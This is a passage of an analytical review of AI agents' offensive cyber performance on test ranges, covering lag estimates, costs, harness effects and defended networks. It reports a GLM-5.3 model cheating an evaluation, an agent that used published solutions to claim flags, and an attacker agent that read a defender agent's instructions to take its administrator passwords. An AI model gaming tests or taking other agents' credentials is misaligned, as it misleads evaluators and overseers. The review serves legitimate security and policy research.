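The price of an attempt can be misleading if most attempts fail. DeepSeek V4-Pro is extremely cheap, but a hundred dollars' worth of attempts is little use to an attacker if none gets past the early steps. According to Faisal, each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in usage fees. The model succeeds three times in ten on Doing Life and once in ten on Doing Life Advanced, so if failed runs cost the same, a completion would cost about $140 on average on the first and about $420 on the second. The real figures could be higher, because a failed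 attempt may continue until it has used its whole budget.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy on every attempt, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9 gives a median of $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra and $50 for the cheapest run by GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, therefore solved a much harder range for roughly what Kimi K3.1 Pro may cost per completion on an easier one. Most attackers could not buy such runs, though, because AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off.

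### How many months behind?

AISI estimates the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Opus 4.6 came out four months earlier, in February, and Opus 4.5 just under seven months earlier, in November 2025. These two gaps give the July estimate of four to seven months.

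DeepSeek V4-Pro only partly fits AISI's estimate. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it scored below a model seven months older, so it was more than seven months behind there. AISI's estimated range describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general.

For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had estimated a lag of six to ten months from its internal tests. The two estimates overlap, and each depends on a few models. The method is also coarse, because it can only measure the lag back to an existing model. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the narrow tasks, its closest match might have been Opus 4.5, which would have lengthened the estimated lag by about three months.

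Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag depends on the same kind of match, in this case with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 24 October, about four and a half months later. AISI says that the gap has "broadly held".

The lag is a little longer if measured to the publication of the weights. Maier reports that Moonshot promised them by 4 November, which would make the lag almost five months. For Kimi K3, Moonshot also planned to publish the weights after launching the service, in that case 11 days later. A difference of that size hardly matters next to the other uncertainties. The launch date shows when the developer had a model of that quality, but Moonshot can still monitor users and close accounts until the weights are out. The publication date therefore shows how long defenders have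 before those controls disappear.

The choice of closed model can change the answer by more than this. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges, closed models had reached this level by April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about six months behind at its launch. The gap is between six and seven months if measured to the promised release date for the weights. Counting from April is arguably more relevant to defenders, because some of them had access to Mythos Preview from then.

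The July and December estimates are also hard to compare because they come from different tests. The December figure rests on ranges alone, and on ranges GLM-5.2 had been almost seven months behind. On that comparison, the lag has shortened by more than two months, but with Mythos Preview as the match, it has barely changed. We can't tell which is right from two models tested on different ranges, and AISI's "broadly held" seems a fair reading.

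Open-weight models can also fall further behind in ability while their lag in months stays the same or even shrinks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' time horizon, the length of task they complete reliably, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. At the earlier pace, a model eight months behind (the middle of the 2025 lag estimate) could handle tasks half as long as the frontier model could. At the later pace, a model five and a half months behind (the middle of the July lag estimate) could handle tasks slightly less than half as long. The shorter lag may therefore not mean that open-weight models are any closer in ability.

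AISI warned in July that the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they could, at least on networks with a planted path. Faisal reports that AISI now considers it likely that open-weight models will match today's best closed models during 2027. A lag of four to seven months from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would put that between January and April. To catch up, an open-weight model would have to find its own paths instead of following planted ones, and none has yet done so on AISI's ranges.

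## Do testers outside these two institutes find the same?

Outside testers also find that open-weight models trail the best closed ones but are quickly getting further through simulated networks. They disagree about which open-weight models are strongest, probably in part because each team uses its own networks, limits and harness, and the harness alone can greatly change a model's result.

### Early failures at full attack chains

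At the start of 2026, none of the models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested could complete a multi-stage attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten models on 32 challenges, all in the same harness. Four were open-weight: GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1, Seed-OSS-36B and an early version of Kimi K2. Each model had five attempts at each challenge and got credit if any succeeded.

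Seventeen challenges had a single vulnerable machine, and seven had several machines, usually including some harmless ones. In five more, the agent had to get through one machine to reach the next. The last three had a web application firewall, which filters suspicious web traffic, in front of the target.

GLM-4.7, the best-performing open-weight model, solved 41 per cent of the single-machine challenges, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2. When there were several machines to choose from, GLM-4.7's score fell to 21 per cent, but GPT-5.2's fell only to 37. Both scored about 7 per cent on the chains, where the highest score was 13 per cent. Every agent failed the hardest chain, which combined three flaws across two connected parts of a network. The best agents got into the first machine but no further.

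The laboratory also combined the four kinds of challenge into one weighted score between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. GLM-4.7 had 0.166 and Kimi K2 had 0.063. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any firewall, but their results table credits Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 with getting past one of the three. Without that credit, MiniMax-M2.1 would drop from 0.153 to about 0.09, and the top two would still rank first and second.

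The main conclusion, that models could not yet plan their way through a complex network, is now out of date. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones two months later, and the open-weight Kimi K3 finished it in July. It is less clear whether the firewall result still holds, because the defended networks that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed in December relied on other protections, such as antivirus software.

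### A set of networks that others can rerun

In June, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai published AgentCyberRange, a test platform that other researchers can download and run. They describe it as the first open platform with several ranges.

In one part of the test, an agent looks for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In the other, it attacks eight networks of 15 to 23 machines each, about the size of The Last Ones. The networks have 156 machines in total, of which 113 are decoys that lie on no attack path. The agent starts with only the address of the entry point, so it must first break in. A program then checks each machine for evidence that the agent took control of it. Each attempt at a network ends after 500 steps or two hours.

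The table shows average results over three attempts, except where it says otherwise.

| Model | Developer of the harness | Web flaws found | Network tasks solved | Network tasks solved in any of three attempts | Minutes per network attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 14.6% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 92 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | Alibaba | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 90 |
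| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | Anthropic | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% | 81 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | Anthropic | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% | 111 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | Moonshot | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% | 104 |

GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many network tasks as any other model. DeepSeek V4-Pro came fairly close to Opus 4.7, though the Opus figures exclude 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. Results also varied between attempts. In an average attempt on the web applications, V4-Pro found about 8 per cent of the flaws, and across three attempts combined it found 18 per cent.

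The two-hour time limit may have held some models back. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per network attempt, so many of its attempts must have run close to the limit. A model that responds slowly, perhaps only because its provider's servers are busy, gets less done in two hours than an equally skilled model that responds quickly.

Liu and colleagues at Fudan also gave the agents hints. A map of the network helped several of them very little. When the researchers also named the machines' specific weaknesses, the network score of GPT-5.5, the best agent in the test, rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent, but it still failed more than half the tasks.

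The scores leave out some successes. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, but got no credit because the flaw was not on the researchers' list. The platform also does not cover attacks on the Windows systems that manage accounts across a company. It builds its networks from containers, which are lighter than the virtual machines UK AISI uses.

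### Why the agents stall

Agents often stalled when they already had the information they needed. In one AgentCyberRange network, they took over a company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the credentials that led further in. They also spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. The agents at Shanghai AI Laboratory had both problems too.

A common explanation is that models forget what they found earlier in a long attack. In *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues tested this at the University of Virginia with two generations of PentestGPT, a harness for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They ran the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the older version, where a person carries out each action the model proposes but makes no decisions, and Claude Opus 4.8 in the newer one, which runs by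 itself. The agents attacked three public practice machines one at a time, so this was not a test on a network.

Both combinations solved the easiest machine every time. Opus 4.8 also solved the other two in all three attempts at each, completing all 14 subtasks on the researchers' checklists. Kimi K2.5 solved neither, completing 7 of 14 subtasks in its one attempt at the first, and 9 and 7 in two attempts at the second. Because the model and the harness changed together, the results can't separate their effects. The models may also have seen the published solutions for all three machines in training.

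The researchers then added a record of what the agent had already examined, which it could consult before deciding what to do. Neither combination became more successful. In the older harness, where the researchers tried the record only on the easiest machine, the model took nearly three times as long to reason in each round. In the newer harness, the record didn't help because the agents had not been repeating forgotten work before it was added.

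Kimi K2.5's three stalled attempts looked more like bad planning. In each, the model found evidence of a way forward but didn't act on it. It usually kept trying small variations of an approach that had already failed. In one attempt it forgot earlier work for a while, but the final stall had other causes. Three attempts are not much evidence, though they fit what happened at Fudan. They also make bad planning a more plausible reason for GLM-5.2's stall on The Last Ones, which AISI could not explain from the step counts.

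### Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen, an American company that sells technology and cybersecurity services to the US government, has tested more models than any of these research groups. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks nine American and nine Chinese models on the company's Cyber Weapon Index. The index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in software without seeing its source code and one for attacking a live test network.

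The network runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and the final goal is administrator control of it. Each model attempted the attack both with and without a stolen employee credential. Booz Allen gave the models almost no supporting software, to measure what they could do alone. It scored them using the network's logs and ignored their own claims.

The table gives seven of the 18 results from the first edition, in index order.

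| Model | Attack score | Flaw-finding score | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 86 | 74 | 80 | Control of the network |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 39 | 46 | Movement between machines |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 38 | 38 | 38 | Movement between machines |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 47 | 27 | 37 | Control of the network |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 22 | 36 | Theft of credentials |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 34 | 13 | 23 | Movement between machines |
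| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 0 | 13 | First access |

Four models, including GLM-5.2, took control of the network at least once. Only Mythos did so reliably, succeeding in every attempt with the stolen credential. It was also the only model to succeed without one.

The attack score is more useful here than the index. Kimi K3 ranks one place above GLM-5.2 on the index because it is better at finding flaws, but GLM-5.2 got further into the network. The flaw-finding scores are also hard to reconcile with the text. Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, one of the two tests behind the flaw-finding score, yet eight of the 18 models have a flaw-finding score of zero.

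Booz Allen revised the rankings a week after publishing them, leaving the original report unchanged and adding an addendum that supersedes the first rankings where noted. Sanabria (2026), who writes about computer security for defenders, interprets the new charts in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* as showing that GPT-6 Astra had joined Mythos in completing the attack reliably, while GLM-5.2 and two other models completed it occasionally. He notes that Booz Allen left out the cost of the attacks. He also assumes that the network had no security controls or active defenders to stop the models, although Booz Allen calls it "defended".

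By the end of October, Booz Allen (2026) had extended the index to 30 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first and took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a credential. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, came seventh and was the only non-American model in the top ten. Its attack score was 70, compared with 47 for GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model in the first edition. The highest American score was still 86.

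Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. On the day it published the index, Booz Allen (2026) launched Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by AI agents. In the report, it also calls for binding deadlines for power companies, hospitals and others to show that they can withstand such attacks, which would bring firms like Booz Allen more work. This interest is a reason to be careful with its forecasts, such as its September estimate that most models would be able to complete the whole attack within six months. The attack scores are somewhat more reliable because they rest on logs, but Booz Allen does not say in its description of the method how many attempts they are based on.

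### How much the harness can change

Booz Allen's most important result is that Claude Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos when the company gave it an attack harness. Without the harness, Sonnet had ranked 15th (Constantin, 2026, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*) and had usually got no further than first access.

The result covers one closed model, and Booz Allen gave no score for it. Booz Allen didn't rank all 18 models again with a harness, so it is unclear whether the others would have gained as much. It says nobody yet knows how far open-weight or Chinese models would get with harnesses built to suit them.

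Other harness changes have made little difference. The memory record at the University of Virginia took extra time and didn't help. All six of the Fudan researchers' agents had failed some network tasks because these required several dependent steps. A newer PentestGPT, built specially for penetration testing, failed them too. A harness probably helps most when it supplies something the model lacks, and a model that doesn't identify which of its findings matter may need more than better tools.

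The uncertainty matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who downloads a model can pair it with any harness and keep using the same copy as harnesses improve. Tests of the model alone, like Booz Allen's, may therefore be a poor guide to what it could do a year later.

### Why the scores don't share a scale

A score from one of these tests depends on the harness, the budget and the target as well as the model. Claude Opus 5, for example, took over Booz Allen's whole network every time. But when Lovelace and colleagues ran it three times in the newer PentestGPT against a single practice machine, with a limit of 60 decisions per attempt, it never got in. It spent nearly all its decisions on exploring and testing. The practice machine may have been harder in some ways than Booz Allen's network, or the harness may have led the model to break the job into too many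 small pieces.

Budgets can have just as large an effect. AISI's strongest published result is GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy. Its fastest successful run took more than five hours, so every run would have failed under AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit.

Testers also differ in what they accept as success. Irregular recorded successes by GLM-5.3 on multi-stage attacks, but the model broke its instructions in a separate evaluation, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A tester who checks only the final answer may credit a model with a skill it didn't use. Booz Allen's logs and AgentCyberRange's checks on each machine give some protection against this.

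DeepSeek V4-Pro's three results (12 per cent on AgentCyberRange, an attack score of 34 from Booz Allen and a step count on The Last Ones) therefore can't be compared directly. It is safer to compare models within one test, and safest when they also share a harness, which models on AgentCyberRange don't always do. GLM-5.1 solved twice as many network tasks there as Kimi K2.6, but GLM-5.1 used Anthropic's harness and Kimi K2.6 used Moonshot's, so part of the gap may come from the harness. Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models through one harness as a next step, and an open platform makes that much easier for other teams.

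### Where the testers agree and where they differ

Every one of these teams ranked a closed model first. The Chinese institutions, Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory, also put the leading American models ahead of the Chinese open-weight ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's July estimate of four to seven months.

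The teams agree that newer models go further, although most tested each model line only once. The clearest case is Booz Allen's, where scores rose from 47 to 70 in under two months, because both scores come from the same test.

Testers outside the two institutes also agree that chained attacks are harder than single tasks. In AgentCyberRange's web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws that took two interactions to reach and 11 per cent of those that took six. It solved a larger share of the network tasks than of the web tasks, but the web tasks were harder in other ways, because it had to find flaws hidden anywhere in a large application and had far fewer steps to do so.

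The ranking of the open-weight models is less clear. Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, but GLM-5.2 got further on Booz Allen's network. Kimi K3 may be relatively weak on Windows systems, or may depend more on its harness. The difference could also be chance, because such scores come from few attempts.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's position changes even more. AISI placed it below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, but Booz Allen placed it above the newer Sonnet 5. AISI tested the models with a harness, while Booz Allen used almost none for its first ranking. Sonnet nearly matched Mythos once it had a harness, so the most likely explanation is that Booz Allen's first ranking understated Sonnet's ability, not that DeepSeek V4-Pro is the better attacker.

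## What does it mean when a model completes the attack?

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, which proves that it can complete the range with AISI's tools and budget. The result doesn't show how often the model would succeed over more attempts, or how it would do on a real company's network.

### What ten attempts can establish

We assume that a model has a fixed chance of finishing a particular range, which we call its true rate, and that no attempt affects the next. Testers see only the number of completions, which many different true rates could have produced.

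A 95 per cent confidence interval covers the success rates that fit the result reasonably well. In the exact version, the upper end is the rate at which a result this low or lower would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which a result this high or higher would be equally rare. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 attempts on Zero Energy. A model with a true success rate of p would do that with probability (1 − p)^12, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.26, so the upper end of the interval is about 26 per cent. A model that succeeds on one attempt in four would still fail all 12 about 3 per cent of the time.

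The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

| Completions | Example | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5 on Doing Life Advanced | 0 to 31% |
| 0 of 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Zero Energy | 0 to 26% |
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 0.3 to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Doing Life | 7 to 65% |
| 7 of 10 | Best US model on The Last Ones in July | 35 to 93% |
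| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74 to 100% |

Kimi K3's single completion is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from near zero to almost half. A model with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10). If testers try five such models, the chance that at least one finishes is 92 per cent. A "first completion" therefore depends partly on how many models the institutes test, and the first model to finish may be no better than others that narrowly failed.

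Small differences between models mean even less. On Doing Life Advanced, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once and Mythos 5 never did. If two models both had a true completion rate of 5 per cent, there would be a 48 per cent chance that one finished at least once and the other never did.

Larger gaps are more informative. If Kimi K3 had the same true completion rate as the closed model that finished The Last Ones six times in ten, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 6 per cent of the time. For the model with seven completions, the figure is 2 per cent. Kimi K3 also completed far fewer steps on average, so it was almost certainly weaker than the leading US models in July.

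A hundred attempts would give a much more precise estimate. If ten succeeded, the true completion rate would probably be between about 5 and 18 per cent. The attempts would cost about $4,600 at GLM-5.2's estimated price of $46 a run. A government institute can afford that, though long runs also occupy the cyber range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes leave little doubt that it can solve Zero Energy, but that range is only one example of a well-secured company network. More attempts on it wouldn't show how the model would do against others.

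### Why "completed" and "did not complete" are weak labels

A model completes the attack when it reaches the goal the designers chose. On Zero Energy, the agent had to recover an administrator's password in scrambled form. AISI itself considers this goal narrow, according to Zorz. A criminal who got that far would usually still have to steal data or shut systems down, and the range doesn't test either.

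An agent can also reach the goal without using the skills the test is meant to measure. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a commercial practice network with 27 flags. One run appeared to have found 19 of them, but the agent had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. In a different experiment, the attacking agent shared a machine with an agent defending the network. It read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, and used those passwords to get past the defences. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

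"Without human help" can also be slightly imprecise. During long sessions, the agent sometimes paused to wait for instructions, and an operator sent the word "continue". The operator gave no advice, but an unattended agent would have stopped there.

Failures are at least as hard to interpret as successes. Claude Opus 4.5 made ten single-agent attempts on the same 27-flag network, and eight of them ended with one flag or none because connections dropped or tools froze. Its best attempt found eight flags, so the average makes the model look much weaker than it was.

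Whether a model completes the attack can also depend on the time limit. On another network, which simulated two organisations with separate account systems, Opus 4.6 controlled 3 of 15 machines after its first session of about four hours. It took over both organisations after about 48 hours of work across several sessions, so a test with a ten-hour limit would have recorded the attack as incomplete.

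An agent that stalls well before any limit may lack security skill or the ability to sustain a long plan, and AISI could not tell which had stopped GLM-5.2. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw a clear case of the second problem in sessions longer than eight hours. The harness's summaries of earlier work left out passwords and other findings, and the agent then repeated its searches. The researchers had the agent save its findings in files, which reduced the repetition but didn't end it. The stalls seen at the University of Virginia looked more like bad planning than lost memory.

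One way to find out whether a model lacked skill or stamina would be to start it at the step where it stalled, with everything it needs from the earlier steps. If it completes the step, it had the skill and probably lacked stamina. The difference matters particularly for open-weight models because a better harness or a larger budget might make up for missing stamina, which would make copies that people have already downloaded more capable. A missing skill probably requires further training or a new model.

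### How the ranges differ from real networks

UK AISI and CAISI limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to attacks on "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" in which the model is given direction and initial access. Most of these limits come from the simulated network used in the test.

The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts, so an agent can scan every machine and guess passwords for hours without hurting its score. On a monitored network, defenders could notice this and stop the attack early. Current agents seem to be bad at avoiding detection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told theirs to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but in one run the monitoring software still produced 4,157 alerts in the first 32 minutes.

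The simulated network has a planted path through it, so an agent that keeps trying always has a route to find. On a real network, the available openings may lead nowhere useful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

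Zero Energy removed the planted path and added defences, but it still differs from most companies' networks. Zorz lists other differences that AISI acknowledged. No security team watched the network, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. The company had no real users and no old, half-forgotten systems. All its systems ran on its own premises, which AISI called unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security.

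Some of these differences probably make the range harder than a real network. Real employees reuse passwords and open malicious attachments, and old systems often have flaws that nobody has fixed. Ordinary activity can also hide an intruder. But a larger network has more dead ends, and cloud services require skills that the range doesn't test. Size alone may not protect a network, though. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention that ARTEMIS, an earlier system of agents, outperformed nine of the ten human participants in a test on a university network with 8,000 machines.

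Not every organisation can count on its defenders either. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (a separate body from CAISI), carried out authorised attacks on two organisations that run critical infrastructure and gained control of their central account systems. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion. A range without active defenders may be fairly realistic for an organisation like the other one.

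### What happens when someone defends the network?

In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported that an attacking agent had a success rate of 41 to 100 per cent on ranges without defenders, and that adding AI agents as defenders reduced this to between 0 and 55 per cent. The attacker in all the defended tests was Opus 4.6, a closed model that AISI had found about as capable as the open-weight GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks.

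The researchers ran tests with a defender on four networks. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. On two of the networks, the attacker spent an hour looking for flags. On the other two, the researchers counted the machines under the attacker's full control. CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government exercises, provided these last two networks. One simulated a technology company, and the other was the network with two organisations.

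| Network | No defender | Strongest defence tested | Weakest defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | Both taken over | 0 of 15 machines | 0 of 15 machines |

The headline range of 0 to 55 per cent leaves out the weaker defences. The 55 per cent comes from the technology company, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, or 85 per cent, as many as without a defender. On the 30-machine network, a defender confined to one machine made almost no difference. If all the defences count, the attackers' success rate ranged from 0 to 85 per cent. The 41 per cent used for comparison also needs adjusting, because it is an average over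 eight networks and the researchers defended only two of them. On the four networks in the table, undefended success ranged from 67 to 100 per cent.

Some of the defenders' complete victories would also be useless to a company. On the 30-machine network, the defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable. The researchers counted the flags the attacker captured but did not measure whether anyone could still use the servers. On the two CYBER RANGES networks, the defenders also had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords for every machine and full documentation. A real security team has most of that information, but it seldom knows when an attack will begin.

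The results for the two CYBER RANGES networks come from only one run with each defender. On the technology company's network, the drop from 11 machines to 6 may not be due to the defender, because an earlier undefended session also ended with 6 machines after some workstations crashed. The defended attack took three times as long, just over 12 hours instead of about four, which is better evidence that the defender slowed it down.

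On the network with two organisations, the attacker needed about 48 hours when there was no defender. The researchers stopped the defended runs after less than seven and less than five hours because the attacker was no longer making progress. There is good reason to credit Opus 4.6 with stopping the attacker when it was the defender, because it detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. When alias2-mini was the defender, the network's existing protections stopped the attacker. Alias2-mini never detected the attack and put its blocking rules on its own machine.

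In June much the same team published *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a larger test on these two networks. They ran 20 attacks against defender models, again with Opus 4.6 as the attacker. In each run they told it to imitate one of five known hacking groups, and they tested each pairing of group and defender model once per network. By their count, the attacker won all ten runs against the technology company and none of the ten against the two organisations.

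The April result therefore carries over only partly. The defenders did not save the weaker network in any run, but the better one, Opus 4.6, limited the attacker to an average of 4.6 machines, compared with 9.8 for alias2-mini. Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone determined who won, because the two-organisation network was divided into sections that kept the attacker near the edge. But that network also had strong passwords, while the technology company's had default and reused ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of layout from that of basic precautions.

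The labels for run outcomes are uncertain. The researchers defined a compromise as control of the central account system or of at least three machines. They counted one run against the technology company as a compromise even though the attacker took only two machines and stayed at the edge of the network. The attacker also took two machines in a run against the two organisations, but they counted that run as a successful defence because the attacker took the machines after the defender's session had ended.

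The follow-up also misstates the April result as a reduction *by* 0 to 55 per cent instead of *to* 0 to 55 per cent. A reduction by 55 per cent would leave an attacker with almost half its success even in the best case, but the April paper reports cases with no success at all.

Both companies behind the April study benefit from its conclusions. CYBER RANGES sells exercises, and the paper argues that ranges without active defenders are becoming too easy. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company whose staff wrote most of the paper, develops alias2-mini. Its *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* advertises the result as total prevention in "multiple military-grade configurations", but the study had one military scenario, which the team ran once with each of two defender models. The outcome tables are more useful than the headline or the advertising. They suggest that active defence can slow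 or stop an early-2026 agent, but that its effect depends heavily on the defender and on how well the network was secured beforehand.

Nobody has published a comparable test with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the attacker, or with a human security team defending one of AISI's ranges.

### The case that the results overstate the threat

Sceptics can start from how easy the targets are. Criminals could already break into networks as weakly defended as The Last Ones without AI.

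Marcus Hutchins is a security researcher who became known for stopping WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself across millions of computers in 2017. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he takes the argument further and rejects the claim that AI has made attacks so fast that only AI can stop them. He points out that automated attacks are decades old. The Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988, and in 2003 the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds.

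Language models are slow compared with malware like WannaCry, which Hutchins says could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. He also argues that most criminals have little reason to switch to AI, because they use whatever is cheap and good enough, and they can already buy malware and other tools as a service. In his view, the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are not new and do not require AI.

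Hutchins has studied criminal groups' systems for more than a decade, so his account of what they use deserves weight. His examples of old worms are less relevant to what the ranges measure. A worm repeats a fixed method on every vulnerable computer it finds. An agent on a range has to work out what a particular network contains and change its plan when something fails, which has usually required a skilled person. Worms were already spreading quickly years ago, but that doesn't show that this kind of adaptation is unimportant.

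The evidence on basic defences is mixed. They seem to have helped in the tests by Balassone and colleagues, where the better-secured network held in every run. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro got past AISI's baseline defences in three of ten attempts, and the Astra models got through a network that followed many best practices, though they needed time to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, which might give a company a good chance to notice the attack if it has a security team that also works at night.

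Hutchins published his article in September 2026, before any of those AISI results. He also wrote that most attackers were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet", so his claim about criminals describes their current habits and could soon be out of date.

A score can also overstate the threat because it doesn't account for who would use the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it removes a real obstacle between someone and a harmful outcome. A model that completes the attack may do little more than save labour for an expert criminal group, but it may give a novice an ability they never had. A range in which the model works alone doesn't measure either effect.

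### The case that they understate it

The test results can also be read the opposite way, as a floor on what the models can do. In its July comparison, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Zorz reports that AISI expected better harnesses, larger budgets or human guidance to improve on the published Zero Energy results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. This is a large omission because the tests barred human help, while a real attacker can step in whenever the agent gets stuck.

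A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can easily try again. At a true rate of 10 per cent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. This assumes that every attempt starts afresh, as it does on a range. Against a real company, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or end the attacker's access, making later attempts less likely to work.

A success rate too low to be useful against a chosen target could still be profitable for criminals who don't care which company they hit. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent succeeds against 5 per cent of similar, poorly defended networks, and someone already has access to 200 of them. One attempt at each would yield about ten successes. If each attempt cost $42, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs did, the total would be $8,400.

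Testers have also underestimated how quickly models would solve their ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the Astra models later solved it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, then wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

A model's completion rate on a range is a floor for its ability on that range. If a model has finished The Last Ones without help, better tools or more tokens will probably only raise its success rate. But the completion rate could overstate how often the model would succeed against real companies. A model that finishes a range six times in ten might do far worse against a similar network with a good security team, which could stop it before it reaches the goal.

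Published scores probably understate what a determined attacker could get out of an open-weight model on the same test range, and probably overstate how often the model alone would succeed against a monitored network. For a small organisation with weak defences and no monitoring, the overstatement is small, so the scores may understate the risk overall.

### What real attacks add

Real intrusions provide evidence from defended, messy networks with people in them, but investigators usually can't see what was on the attacker's side. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's investigation for the security company Bitdefender, describes one such intrusion, a ransomware attack on schools in Britain. An attacker working with the 3AM ransomware group broke into one school's network and used ordinary Windows tools to reach others.

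Baciu calls the attack a hybrid, in which a person seems to have done some of the work and an AI agent the rest. The main evidence is timing. In nine retries, the next version of a failed command arrived 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was a small correction or a complete rewrite. A person would probably need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which fits a person reading the results and deciding what to do next. Some commands also contained mistakes typical of a model working from memory, such as connection details that didn't match the software's documentation.

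If Baciu is right, the model did the repetitive work of reading errors and trying again, and a person chose the direction. None of the range tests measure a person and a model working together this way. The model can be much less capable than it would have to be to carry out a full attack alone, because the person can take over wherever it gets stuck. An open-weight model that never finishes The Last Ones could therefore still be useful to such an attacker. The case also partly supports Hutchins, since none of the attacker's tools were new and defenders already know the techniques.

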